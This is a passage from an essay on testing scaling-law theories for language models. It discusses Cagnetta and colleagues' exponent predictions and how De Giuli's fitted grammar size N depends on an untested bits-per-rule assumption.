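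Agreement on one dataset could easily be chance. A wrong theory that was equally likely to predict any exponent from 0.05 to 0.35 would come within 0.025 of the right value about one time in six. A second dataset helps only if the theory predicts a clearly different value for it. Here the two predictions differ by 0.044, which is about 1.6 standard errors. A rule that gave 0.17 for every text would be within 1.2 standard errors of both. Texts with much larger or smaller predicted exponents would be a harder test.

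Cagnetta and colleagues also tested more than the ratio. Their theory predicts how loss falls for each context length. If each curve is rescaled using *n*^(2β) for data and *n*^γ for loss, the curves should coincide, and they nearly did. For TinyStories, the curves matched visibly less well when β was outside its error range or γ was outside 0.31 to 0.34. A wrong theory would be less likely to pass this test by luck than to match the ratio alone.

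The one exception was a Llama-style transformer trained on TinyStories, for which the curves matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. A β of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25, yet the transformer's overall loss was still compatible with an exponent of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

The result also covers a limited range. On WikiText, correlations between tokens weaken with distance at two different rates, and β comes from distances up to about 32 tokens, the farthest these transformers could learn to use. Current language models train on trillions of tokens and read far longer contexts. The rescaling treats the floor of the loss as negligible, which can make exponents look too small. These exponents are therefore not directly comparable with those in the Chinchilla law.

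### A count of 70 or 10,000

*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) shows how a fitted parameter can depend on an assumption that the data do not test. The paper's theory treats a language as a randomly chosen grammar. The grammar's rules act on *N* hidden symbols, which are categories somewhat like "noun phrase", and eventually produce words. The theory predicts how much a longer context helps a language model guess the next token.

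De Giuli fitted it to published curves for four language models, reading the points off the graphs by hand and adjusting some fits manually. On C4, a large collection of web text, the fitted *N* was between 65 and 74 for all four. Because these values are so close, *N* might appear to reflect a property of English.

But the fit assumes that a text reveals one bit of information about its own particular grammar each time it uses a new rule. De Giuli replaced this with 0.05 bits and got equally good fits, with *N* near 10,000. The reason is the same as for *y* = *abx* in an earlier section. For long contexts, the predicted benefit of context is approximately

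$$c\,a\,N^{1-a}K^{a-1}$$

where *K* is the length of the context, *a* sets how fast the benefit declines, and *c* is the assumed number of bits. The data determine *a* from the shape of the curve, but *c* and *N* affect only its height. For the language model OLMo, *a* is 0.363 and *N* is 68. Dividing *c* by 20 while keeping the height the same multiplies *N* by 20^(1/0.637), or about 110, which gives roughly 7,500. All four language models gave similar counts because De Giuli used the same *c* for each of them, and a different *c* would have moved all four counts together.

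In De Giuli's theory, the relation between a word's frequency and its rank changes at a rank of about *N*. In large collections of text in English and several other languages, this change occurs at a rank of around 10,000. This outside evidence therefore implies an *N* of around 10,000, which differs from the first fit by a factor of more than 100.

A mismatch like this does not show whether the error is in the fitted value, the outside measurement, or the assumption that both refer to the same quantity. De Giuli considers two explanations. The curves may reflect only part of the complexity of language, so that 70 is right for that part, or each new rule may reveal much less than one bit. If *c* is treated as unknown, the two values do not conflict, because the curves are then consistent with both.

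Choosing *c* = 0.05 makes the two values agree, but this agreement is not evidence for 10,000, because *c* was chosen to produce it. De Giuli therefore does not treat the fitted values of *N* as quantitative. To use them, a researcher would first have to determine *c* without these curves, for instance by training a language model on text from artificial grammars with a known number of symbols. Even then, *c* might be different for natural language.
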